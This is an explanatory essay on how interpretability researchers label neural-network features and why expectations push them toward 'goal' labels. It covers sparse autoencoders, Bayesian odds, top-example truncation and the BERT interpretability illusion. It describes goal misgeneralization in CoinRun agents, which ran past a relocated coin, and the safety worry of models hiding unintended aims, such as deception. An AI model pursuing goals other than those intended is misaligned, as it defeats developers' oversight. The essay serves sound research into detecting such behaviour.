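# How expectations lead people and language models to label ambiguous network features as goals

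## How features are labelled and when a label names a goal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, not from rules that a programmer writes. The engineers who train it therefore don't know in advance how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working out what the parts of a trained network do. One reason they do this is safety. A model with an aim that its developers never intended could behave well for as long as good behaviour served that aim, and researchers hope to find the aim inside the network even when the outputs don't show it.

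Researchers who look inside a network find numbers, which they must then describe in words. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: split the network into components, describe what each component does, and test the description. They consider a description a hypothesis until it has been tested, and they regret that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. The difference matters a good deal when the description is "this is what the model wants".

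### From activity to label

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network whose activity a researcher can measure on each input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activity occurs almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is also active, but more weakly, on other bridges and tourist sights.

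A single neuron is the simplest kind of feature, but neurons are often polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. No short label would fit a neuron that is active on cake recipes, Korean text and closing brackets in code, for example. Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features of the same type as the bridge feature. They found the neurons much harder to interpret, because a neuron was typically active in multiple unrelated contexts. A common explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, and gives each concept a direction that runs across many neurons.

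The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. If x is the list of activity values at one layer of the model, the SAE first computes an activity for each feature i and then rebuilds x from those activities:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

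ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises heavy use of features, so most features stay at zero on any one input. For a sentence about fog on the Golden Gate Bridge, the SAE might represent the model's activity as some amount each of a bridge feature, a weather feature and several others. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, but not all of it, so the copy is imperfect. Not every SAE feature has one clear meaning, either. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing failures of automated labelling, has a category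 for features that are active on mixed examples with no coherent pattern.

Training an SAE produces features without names. To name one, a researcher runs a large dataset through the model, records the feature's activity on each token, and ranks the inputs. The highest-ranked inputs are called the feature's top-activating examples. A labeler, who may be a person or a language model, reads them and writes a short description of what they have in common. This description is the label, which many papers call an explanation. In 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, published a pipeline that marks the active words in each excerpt. In one of its illustrations, the marked phrases in three excerpts are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A labeler would probably write "idioms" for this feature.

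The last step is to test the label on inputs that the labeler has not seen. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labeler sees up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activity. Each example is a token with up to 32 tokens before it. The test uses different articles and combines up to 50 excerpts on which the feature is active with 50 random excerpts on which it is not. A harder version uses inactive excerpts on which a similar feature is active. Two language models each write labels, then try to predict whether the feature is active from only the other's label and an excerpt. The label's explanation score measures how well these predictions succeed. A test like this can show that a label is too broad or too narrow. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the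 label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Language models label most features because there are too many for people to label by hand. According to Kim and colleagues, an SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while studies that rely on manual inspection usually cover around a hundred. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

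None of these labels can be checked against a known correct answer. Kim and colleagues report that different labelling models bring different prior assumptions to the task and often produce contradictory descriptions of the same feature. Prior beliefs can also mislead people. The first problem Sharkey and colleagues list with top-activating examples is that the method relies on human prior beliefs, so interpreters may project familiar concepts onto a network that works with unfamiliar ones.

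The procedure also uses only the text that activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model could find no pattern in them. But the feature clearly made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next.

### Four claims behind one label

A label like "coin" or "deception" is a noun, so the reader has to infer how the feature relates to what it names. A "coin" feature may respond to coins, represent them, or change what the model does about them, or coins may be something the model pursues. Researchers easily switch between these readings, but evidence that supports one can give very little support to another.

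Saying that a feature responds to X reports a correlation, and top-activating examples are evidence of that correlation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". In the loosest usage they describe, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. They point out that this usage leaves unclear what a state is about. For example, a simple cell in the visual cortex responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. It could equally be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and under the loose usage it represents all three.

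Stricter accounts add conditions about use. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that a state represents X if it carries information about X, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour relating to X, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink at the printing works, but a walker who finds the way with it uses only the information about the streets, so it represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary, and Baker and colleagues decline to settle on a single definition. In a label, "represents" can therefore mean anything from correlation alone to causal use.

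Yetman notes in a footnote that the four conditions describe states that are supposed to fit the world, as beliefs are, and not states that the world is supposed to be changed to fit, as desires are. A feature could therefore meet all four conditions with respect to coins and still be a coin detector, without representing coins as a goal.

Evidence that a feature changes behaviour has to come from intervention. One method is steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity by hand to see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues steered a feature they had labelled "code error". It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They noted that these observations showed only that the feature responded to bugs, not that it affected the model's behaviour. When they forced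 the feature to a high level on correct code, the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they forced it to a strongly negative level on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role in how the model deals with bugs. It is not evidence that the model is trying to produce bugs, and nobody has suggested that the model is. The natural reading is that steering changed what the model treated as true. But a feature labelled "deception" or "power" can pass the same kind of test, and in those cases it is tempting to infer a goal from the causal role. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into their deception-related features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

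Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as states that steer behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them and that combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. Steering behaviour distinguishes goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and flexibility distinguishes them from habits. Psychologists can test for this flexibility by training a rat to run to water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat that soon stops running to the old place gives evidence of a goal, while one that keeps running there looks habitual. The marks of a goal in *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for describing goal-directedness in biology, include persistence despite difficulties and the ability to reach the goal from different starting points and by different means.

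A goal label is a claim that a feature represents something the model pursues or intends, not merely something it detects. Justifying one requires two kinds of evidence in addition to top-activating examples. Changing the feature should change which outcome the model chooses, and the model should still pursue the supposed goal when that goal is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

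Even with both kinds of evidence, it can be hard to decide whether a label should name a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They had a language model steer through small grid mazes to a target square. In some mazes a key opened a door, and in others they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The key therefore still affected the model's choices, but in most runs the model did not pick it up, so Arghal and colleagues' word "distractor" seems right and "goal" would be too strong. They could also decode the rough position of the target square from the model's internal activity, but any navigator needs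 that information, and finding it is not the same as finding the aim of reaching the square.

### CoinRun: a coin, a wall and an agent that runs right

A simple video game shows how much these claims can differ. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. It was built for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. Only the coin gives reward.

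In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than the intended reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication.

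Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the game, a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and the baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test which one the agents had learned instead of "go to the coin". The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "go right". The critic, the agents' second component, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, had picked up a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence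 of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

These are old results about small agents, and placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Later research on what agents end up pursuing looks at longer training histories. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents keep valuing properties of objects that were part of their goal only in the first stage of training. CoinRun is still a useful example because everything in it is visible.

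Suppose a researcher finds a feature in such an agent that is active near the coin at the end of a level. In the training levels, the coin, the wall and the approaching reward always occur together, so the top-activating examples look the same whichever of them the feature tracks. At least four labels fit these examples equally well, which makes them rival labels. Only new levels or an intervention can distinguish between them.

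| Label | What it implies | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "coin" | The feature is active wherever a coin appears | It stays inactive on a coin in mid-level |
| "end wall" | The feature is active at the wall, coin or no coin | It stays inactive at a wall with no coin |
| "reward is near" | Activity follows the reward that the agent's critic expects | It stays inactive where the critic's estimate is high |
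| "the agent's goal" | The feature steers the agent, and the agent seeks the coin wherever it lies | The agent runs past a moved coin while the feature is active |

The first three labels differ on what the feature tracks, while the fourth is about what the agent pursues. Even if a feature in Langosco and colleagues' agents tracked coins perfectly on every possible level, "the agent's goal" would be the wrong label for it, because the agents ran past the coin.

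### When the expectation writes the label

Someone who knows that the designers rewarded the coin, and who is looking for the agent's goal, will find the fourth label obvious. Someone who has just read about goal misgeneralization may look at the same pictures and write "end wall". In expectation-driven labelling, the examples fit two or more labels, and the labeller, whether a person or a language model, records the one they expected beforehand as though the examples had ruled out the others. The term describes how the label was chosen, so the label can still be true, and the person who wrote it need not have been careless or dishonest.

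Random labelling errors are easier to detect than errors caused by a shared expectation. A tired labeller who misreads 20 features in 100 will miss some real goals and label some other features as goals by mistake. A second labeller working independently will mostly misread different features, so comparing the two sets of labels exposes many of the mistakes. If both labellers expect goals, however, they will mislabel the same ambiguous features as goals, and their labels will agree even where both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' system treats agreement among several labelling models as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that such agreement may reflect shared biases, and they add separate scores as a second check.

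A label can also be too vague. "Things near the end of a level" is true of the CoinRun feature under every reading, but it rules out very little. "The agent's goal" rules out much more, and in this example the training pictures provide no evidence about whether the possibilities it excludes are false. A vague label can still lead someone to call the feature a goal. For example, a cautious labeler may write "goal-related", meaning only that the feature is active where the coin usually is, and a colleague compiling a list of the agent's goals may then copy it in.

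## Why ambiguous evidence leaves the choice of label to the labeler

A labeler who expects to find a goal and then records one has not necessarily reasoned badly. It depends on how far the evidence could have changed the expectation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, makes it possible to calculate this. For two rival labels, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

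The prior odds measure how much more credible the first label is than the second before the labeler looks at the examples. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing these examples if the first label is true, divided by the probability of seeing them if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds the labeler should hold after seeing the examples.

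### Evidence that fits both labels

In the CoinRun example, a feature is active at the end of a level, where the coin lies next to the wall. One researcher knows that the designers rewarded the coin, and gives a 90% probability (odds of 9:1) that the feature tracks the coin and not the end wall. Another has read about goal misgeneralization and gives a 20% probability (odds of 1:4). These numbers are invented for illustration.

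The two researchers look at ten top-activating examples, and every one shows a coin beside a wall. Such pictures are equally likely under either label, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each example and for all ten together. The researchers' odds should stay at 9:1 and 1:4, and a thousand more such pictures would not change them. If they now write down their labels, one will write "coin" and the other "end wall", only because they started with different beliefs.

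Next they run a level with the coin in the middle, and the feature is active at the coin. Suppose this response has a probability of 0.9 if the feature tracks coins and 0.1 if it tracks end walls. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the two researchers' odds for "coin" become 81:1 and 9:4, or about 99% and 69%. The second researcher now favours "coin" too, and another independent level with the same result would raise their odds to 81:4, or about 95%. If the feature had stayed inactive at the moved coin, the ratio would have been 1/9, and the odds would have fallen to 1:1 and 1:36.

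Ten matching pictures make an unrelated label such as "lava" very unlikely, but the same evidence can be nearly useless for ruling out a close rival. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows this difference in an experiment with written accounts of a model's internal activity in 40 conversations. The true account beat accounts of other activity in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent rivals with one, two or four of its claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time.

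Sometimes several explanations fit a network's behaviour even when researchers have full access to the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports finding many circuits (connected groups of parts) in a small trained network that each accounted for its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in any one circuit computed.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* points out that, with more than two hypotheses, the strength of the evidence for one against all the others depends on prior beliefs about the others. Suppose the response to the moved coin has probability 0.6 under a third label, "an object in an unusual place". A researcher who finds this label and "end wall" equally credible should expect the response with probability 0.35 if "coin" is false, which makes the likelihood ratio about 2.6. If "end wall" is nine times as credible as the third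 label, the probability is 0.15 and the ratio is 6. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree about how much the same test supports "coin", so reporting how well each rival label predicted the result is more informative than reporting a single ratio.

### What the top-activating examples leave out

Researchers usually pick the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly, so these are not a representative sample of when it is active, although the discussion so far has treated them as one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature fires 1,000 times on a dataset, 950 times weakly on pattern B and 50 times strongly on pattern A. The ten top-activating examples all show A, so the label "A" fits all of them but covers only 5% of the firings.

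Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this kind of selection as truncation. If p(x) is the natural distribution of inputs and s(x) is the feature's activity, keeping only inputs with activity above a cutoff m replaces p(x) with

q(x) = p(x) / P(s > m) if s(x) > m, and 0 otherwise

A cutoff excludes all inputs below it, however common they are. A small change in the cutoff may also replace many of the examples. Zhou and colleagues propose a smooth weighting that favours active inputs without excluding the rest. In a simulation at the highest activity level they tested, a slight rise in the target shifted the truncated distribution by 0.035 and the smoothly weighted one by 0.019, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

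Real features can behave like the invented one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives examples of neurons whose typical subject matter changes with how strongly they activate. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe that when a feature responds to more than one thing and one of them dominates the strong activations, labels made from top examples almost always describe only that one. They instead divide the activations into 20 bands and sample 100 activations, giving extra weight to bands that contain few.

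The weighting is necessary because a plain random sample can produce the opposite mistake. There is about a 60% chance that ten random firings of the invented feature would all show B, and a labeler would need nearly 60 firings for a 95% chance of seeing A. It is also unclear whether every firing should count equally. If the weak firings have an activity of 1 and the strong ones an activity of 10, A accounts for about a third of the total activity. A researcher who cares about the feature's largest effects might reasonably start with A, although the label "A" would still be wrong about when the feature is active.

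### Why a sparse autoencoder may keep the cue

Truncation misleads people about a feature they already have. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason why the features an SAE produces may be misleading candidates in the first place. Their subject is text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text varies greatly in its phrasing and in how it divides a problem, but certain words recur, such as "wait". They represent the model's activity on a piece of reasoning as

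h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction for the cue word and a is its strength. The term g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning with the same meaning, and b sets its size. This term has a component along each of k − 1 other directions, v₂ to vₖ. The components are independent normal random values with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1), so the expected squared length of g is 1 regardless of the number of directions.

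Sparse coding then looks for a list of feature activities z that minimises

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the directions v₁ to vₖ, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activities. As in the SAE objective described earlier, λ sets the strength of the penalty on using features. Because the directions are at right angles to one another, each activity can be solved for separately. The solution moves the original value towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it was within λ/2 of zero. The cue's activity is therefore a − λ/2 when a is larger than λ/2.

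The varied part loses much more, because it consists of many small values and the penalty reduces every one of them. A typical value is about b/√(k − 1). Theorem 3.1 of Ma and colleagues gives an upper limit on the expected squared size of what survives:

E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the reduction λ/2 divided by the typical value. As the number of directions grows, u grows and the limit shrinks exponentially.

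As an invented example, suppose a and b are both 1, so that the cue and the varied part start with the same expected squared size, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps an activity of 0.8. If the varied part extends over 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of the varied part's squared size remains. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% remains.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that have no such penalty and instead keep only the K largest activities. With k directions, the expected share of the varied part that survives is at most K/(k − 1) × (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2), which is about 17% for ten activities and 1,000 directions.

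The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions: the directions are exactly at right angles, the SAE already has all the correct ones, the cue has a fixed strength, and the rest of the behaviour is random noise, equally strong in every direction. If real reasoning mostly varied along a few directions, each value would be larger and more would survive. The theorem also describes the best sparse code for one input, not how an SAE is trained. For this reason, Ma and colleagues call its value motivational, and they do not rule out that information about reasoning is distributed over many features.

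Even so, the mechanism explains how a "wait" feature could be mistaken for a reasoning feature. It is more active on reasoning text than on other text, so a comparison of the two will find it, and its top-activating examples will all be pieces of reasoning. Both labels fit this evidence, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. Ma and colleagues then tested real candidates, partly by inserting the cue words into text without reasoning. The same algebra applies to other topics. If the transcripts in which a model deceives someone varied widely but often contained the word "secretly", an SAE could likewise keep a feature for the word and lose most of the other variation, and a researcher looking for deception could readily label it a deception feature.

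### Where expectation enters

When the evidence fits several labels equally well, the labeler's expectations can determine which one they choose. This can happen when they choose inputs, select features to inspect, word the label, or decide to stop checking.

A researcher looking for deception will naturally collect text about deception. If pattern A in the truncation example is deception and the collection contains no examples of B, the feature will seem to respond only to A at every level of activity. Sampling the weak activations would not help, because the researcher left out B before measuring the feature.

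Whether a test can distinguish between labels also depends on the inputs used. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time. On such a sample, the labels "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" would both correctly predict that the feature is inactive, as would almost any label that names something rare.

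Researchers also have to choose a few features out of many thousands, and they often choose those that differ most between text with the property they are looking for and text without it. Ma and colleagues, for example, took the 100 features with the largest differences from each SAE as candidates for testing. If an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them is related to the property, about 820 will still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

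*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The paper includes a similar demonstration with a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, parts of the model's activity correlate significantly with whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Statistical correction can deal with chance findings like these, but it cannot help when a feature really does respond to the word "secretly" and the only mistake is calling it a goal.

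The wording of a label can add a goal without any further evidence. Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing their labelling model to look for repeated words and symbols before it considers meaning, and to avoid speculative labels that the literal patterns don't support. One of their sample labels reads, "Preposition 'to' in phrases that express purpose, intention, or enable an action." This carefully describes a grammatical pattern, but shortening it to "purpose, intention" for a table would make it look like a goal label.

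Labels can easily leave out qualifications. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. Several features share the label "plural nouns", although, according to the accompanying notes, some are active in algebra and others in scientific contexts. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note that qualifies the label with a word such as "mostly" or "sometimes". Readers who see only the labels will take them to be more exact than the experts did.

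Finally, a labeler may be tempted to stop checking once the evidence fits the expected answer. Someone who expects "coin" may accept ten pictures of coins, but ask for more examples if the pictures suggest something else. Suppose a wrong label passes a certain kind of test half the time. If the labeler blames each failure on the test inputs and repeats the test until the label passes, it will pass within three attempts 87.5% of the time. Stopping at the first pass doesn't distort a Bayesian calculation that includes every result, but leaving out the earlier failures does.

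### Expectation as a prior and as a finding

Despite these dangers, a labeler needs expectations. Ten pictures fit an unlimited number of labels, including absurd ones such as "coins, but only on weekdays", and only prior knowledge can exclude most of them. An expectation is well founded when it rests on evidence beyond the examples at hand, such as what the designers rewarded or how the agent behaved in other levels. Both CoinRun researchers have such evidence, so if they had to name the feature before running another level, each would be right to choose the label that seemed more likely.

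Labelers can disagree without being biased, and seeing the same evidence may not reduce their disagreement. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that two people who follow Bayes' rule correctly can disagree more after seeing the same public signal if they have different prior beliefs about several related questions.

The error is counting an expectation twice, which Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) call double updating in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, a person receives signals about whether A or B is true. Each signal favours A, favours B or is ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whether A or B is true, so they should not change the person's belief. But the person interprets each one as support for whichever answer currently seems more likely, remembers only the interpretation, and treats it as a clear signal when updating their belief.

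Fryer and colleagues illustrate this with two people who initially give A probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. A clear signal is correct two-thirds of the time. The first eight signals include three for A, one for B, three ambiguous ones and one that carries no information. Double updating takes the two people to 96/97 (99%) and 1/7 (14%). If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have reached 92% and 57%, and both would have thought A more likely than B.

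Double updating also occurs outside the model. Fryer and colleagues asked 608 people to read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and found that the readers' prior beliefs predicted how they interpreted the summaries. The researchers acknowledge that no experiment of this kind can rule out correct updating from richer prior beliefs. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, found a similar error in a task where people decided which of two causes had produced an effect and then revised their beliefs about both.

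Fryer and colleagues also show that interpreting each signal according to current beliefs is close to the best strategy for someone who must act on it immediately and cares little about later decisions. A labeler who must give every feature one short label is in much the same position. The label may be the best available guess, but it doesn't show how much of that guess came from the examples.

In the CoinRun case, suppose each researcher treats every ambiguous picture as twice as likely under the label they favour. After ten pictures, the first researcher's odds for "coin" have risen from 9:1 to 9,216:1, and the second's have fallen from 1:4 to 1:4,096. The result from the level with the moved coin still multiplies the odds by 9, but the second researcher now gives "coin" a probability of only about 0.2%, when it should be 69%.

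The same error can happen between people. Suppose the first researcher enters "coin" in a catalogue of features based on the 9:1 expectation and the ten uninformative pictures. A colleague with the same background knowledge also starts at 9:1, mistakes the entry for an independent finding, and multiplies the odds by 9 to get 81:1. The level with the moved coin would have justified those odds, but nobody has run it.

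## Labels that change with the examples shown

A label can depend on which part of a feature's activity the labeler sees, as in the invented truncation example. It can also depend on the collection of text, even when every labeler looks only at the strongest activations, because the top-activating examples from one collection may have nothing in common with those from another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described this effect and called it an "interpretability illusion". The phrase now also refers to a different problem in activation patching (copying activity from one input into another to see how the output changes), where the copied activity can change the output through parts of the network that are normally idle.

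### Neuron 221

BERT is a language model that converts a sentence into 768 numbers at its final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as the activity of one neuron. They gave BERT questions from the website Quora and looked at the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly. Three of these were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" seemed a good label.

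The researchers then repeated the search on the same network, changing only the text. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described a plan for a football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract. These examples suggest the label "historical events" or "sentences that begin with a date". With sentences from novels, the top examples showed characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

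A labeler who had seen only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt the label "song titles". More Quora questions would not have helped, because they would be equally consistent with a neuron that responds to song titles everywhere and one that responds to them only on Quora.

### How often people found a pattern

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections of text. These were 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of 203,736 items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

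They ranked the sentences in each corpus by the score x · v, where x is the list of 768 numbers for a sentence and v is a direction. For a single neuron, v is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the neuron's activity. They also used random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions.

Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some held the ten that most activated a random direction, and some held ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators recorded whether each set had a pattern and which sentences showed it. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as equal length or the phrase "coat of arms". Six people took part, and two annotated each set. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were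 top-activating or random.

| Type of set | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences, about 6.8 on average, compared with 5.1 in the random sets that had a pattern.

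People found patterns in the top-activating examples for random directions in BERT as often as they did for real neurons, even though a random direction has no special role in the network. A clear pattern in ten top-activating examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how many different patterns each neuron showed across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. The average was 2.5, but it may come from very few neurons. The paper says that 25 neurons were annotated, but its counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sets. If so, the annotators can have seen at most five neurons on all four corpora.

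### Narrow corpora and neighbouring sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for the illusion: narrow datasets, the way BERT groups similar sentences, and annotator error.

Each corpus contains only a small part of all possible English sentences, and its sentences occupy their own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. A neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus can therefore be far from its top ten in another, and there is no reason to expect the two sets to share a subject.

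Merging the corpora would not necessarily solve this. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, the activity ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the top ten from the merged corpora would all have come from one corpus, so a labeler would not have seen that the other suggested a different label.

Narrow datasets explain why the patterns differ, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that local clustering explains why patterns appear at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in some direction may be close to one another, and nearby sentences tend to share a subject. Annotators can then correctly see that the top ten sentences are all about songs, even though the direction has nothing to do with songs.

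To make this precise, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- If mathematics is a **global concept**, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, whatever the starting point.
- If it is a **dataset-level concept**, there is such a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
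- If it is a **local concept**, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

Top-activating examples can look the same in all three cases. Readers normally take a label such as "mathematics" as a claim about a global concept, which would be wrong, or at least much too broad, in the other two cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the local clustering explanation by comparing how similar the top ten sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten are a cluster of neighbours, the two distributions of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.026 for directions in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for those in which they didn't. The difference is statistically significant for the four corpora together (p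 = 0.0004), but not at the usual 5% level in the two Wikipedia corpora. The overlaps are also small in absolute terms. A global concept could also produce high overlap, but it can't explain a direction whose pattern changes from one corpus to another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested for global concepts without using top examples. For each neuron, they divided a corpus's sentences into five equal groups, ordered by how strongly the sentences activated the neuron, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily with probability 2/5!, or about 1.7%. Among 915 common tokens, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron and token pairs showed a steady trend in each corpus, so a neuron's activity often carries information about which words are present.

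Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. If the corpora were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such pair in ten million, so some global directions probably exist. But most trends found in one corpus don't hold in all four. The tokens with the most consistent trends include "can", "is", "are" and "was", which are very different from the concepts people usually hope to find.

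The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual questions from the Quora corpus, first the 1% that lay furthest from the others and then the furthest 10%. That 1% had filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons.

### What the annotators contributed

The third cause, annotator error, is the closest to expectation-driven labelling, but the experiment provides less evidence about it. Annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions (about 0.58 per direction), while another recorded 40 in 25 (1.6 per direction). Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns came from an annotator's overactive imagination. But the annotators didn't all read the same sets of sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

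The random sets better indicate how easily people see meaningless patterns. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets, and an individual annotator found one about 33% of the time. If the two annotators of each set had decided independently at that rate, both would have found a pattern in about 11% of sets, close to the observed 14%. The comparison is rough with so few sets, but it suggests that much of what annotators saw in random sentences was particular to one person. Requiring two people to find a pattern removed most of these cases.

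Even a careful labeler with no expectations about neuron 221 could mistake a correct description of ten sentences from one corpus for a description of the neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, and the sentences about songs really are about songs. The illusion arises later, when someone applies that description to the neuron itself.

The experiment also didn't vary what the annotators expected, so it cannot show whether prior beliefs changed the patterns they reported. Knowing the corpus may have influenced them (someone who knows that sentences come from Wikipedia may be quicker to notice history), but all the annotators knew this. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore mainly provide evidence about datasets. This evidence is indirectly relevant to expectation because researchers choose the dataset, often with a particular concept in mind.

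### Automatic labels for image neurons

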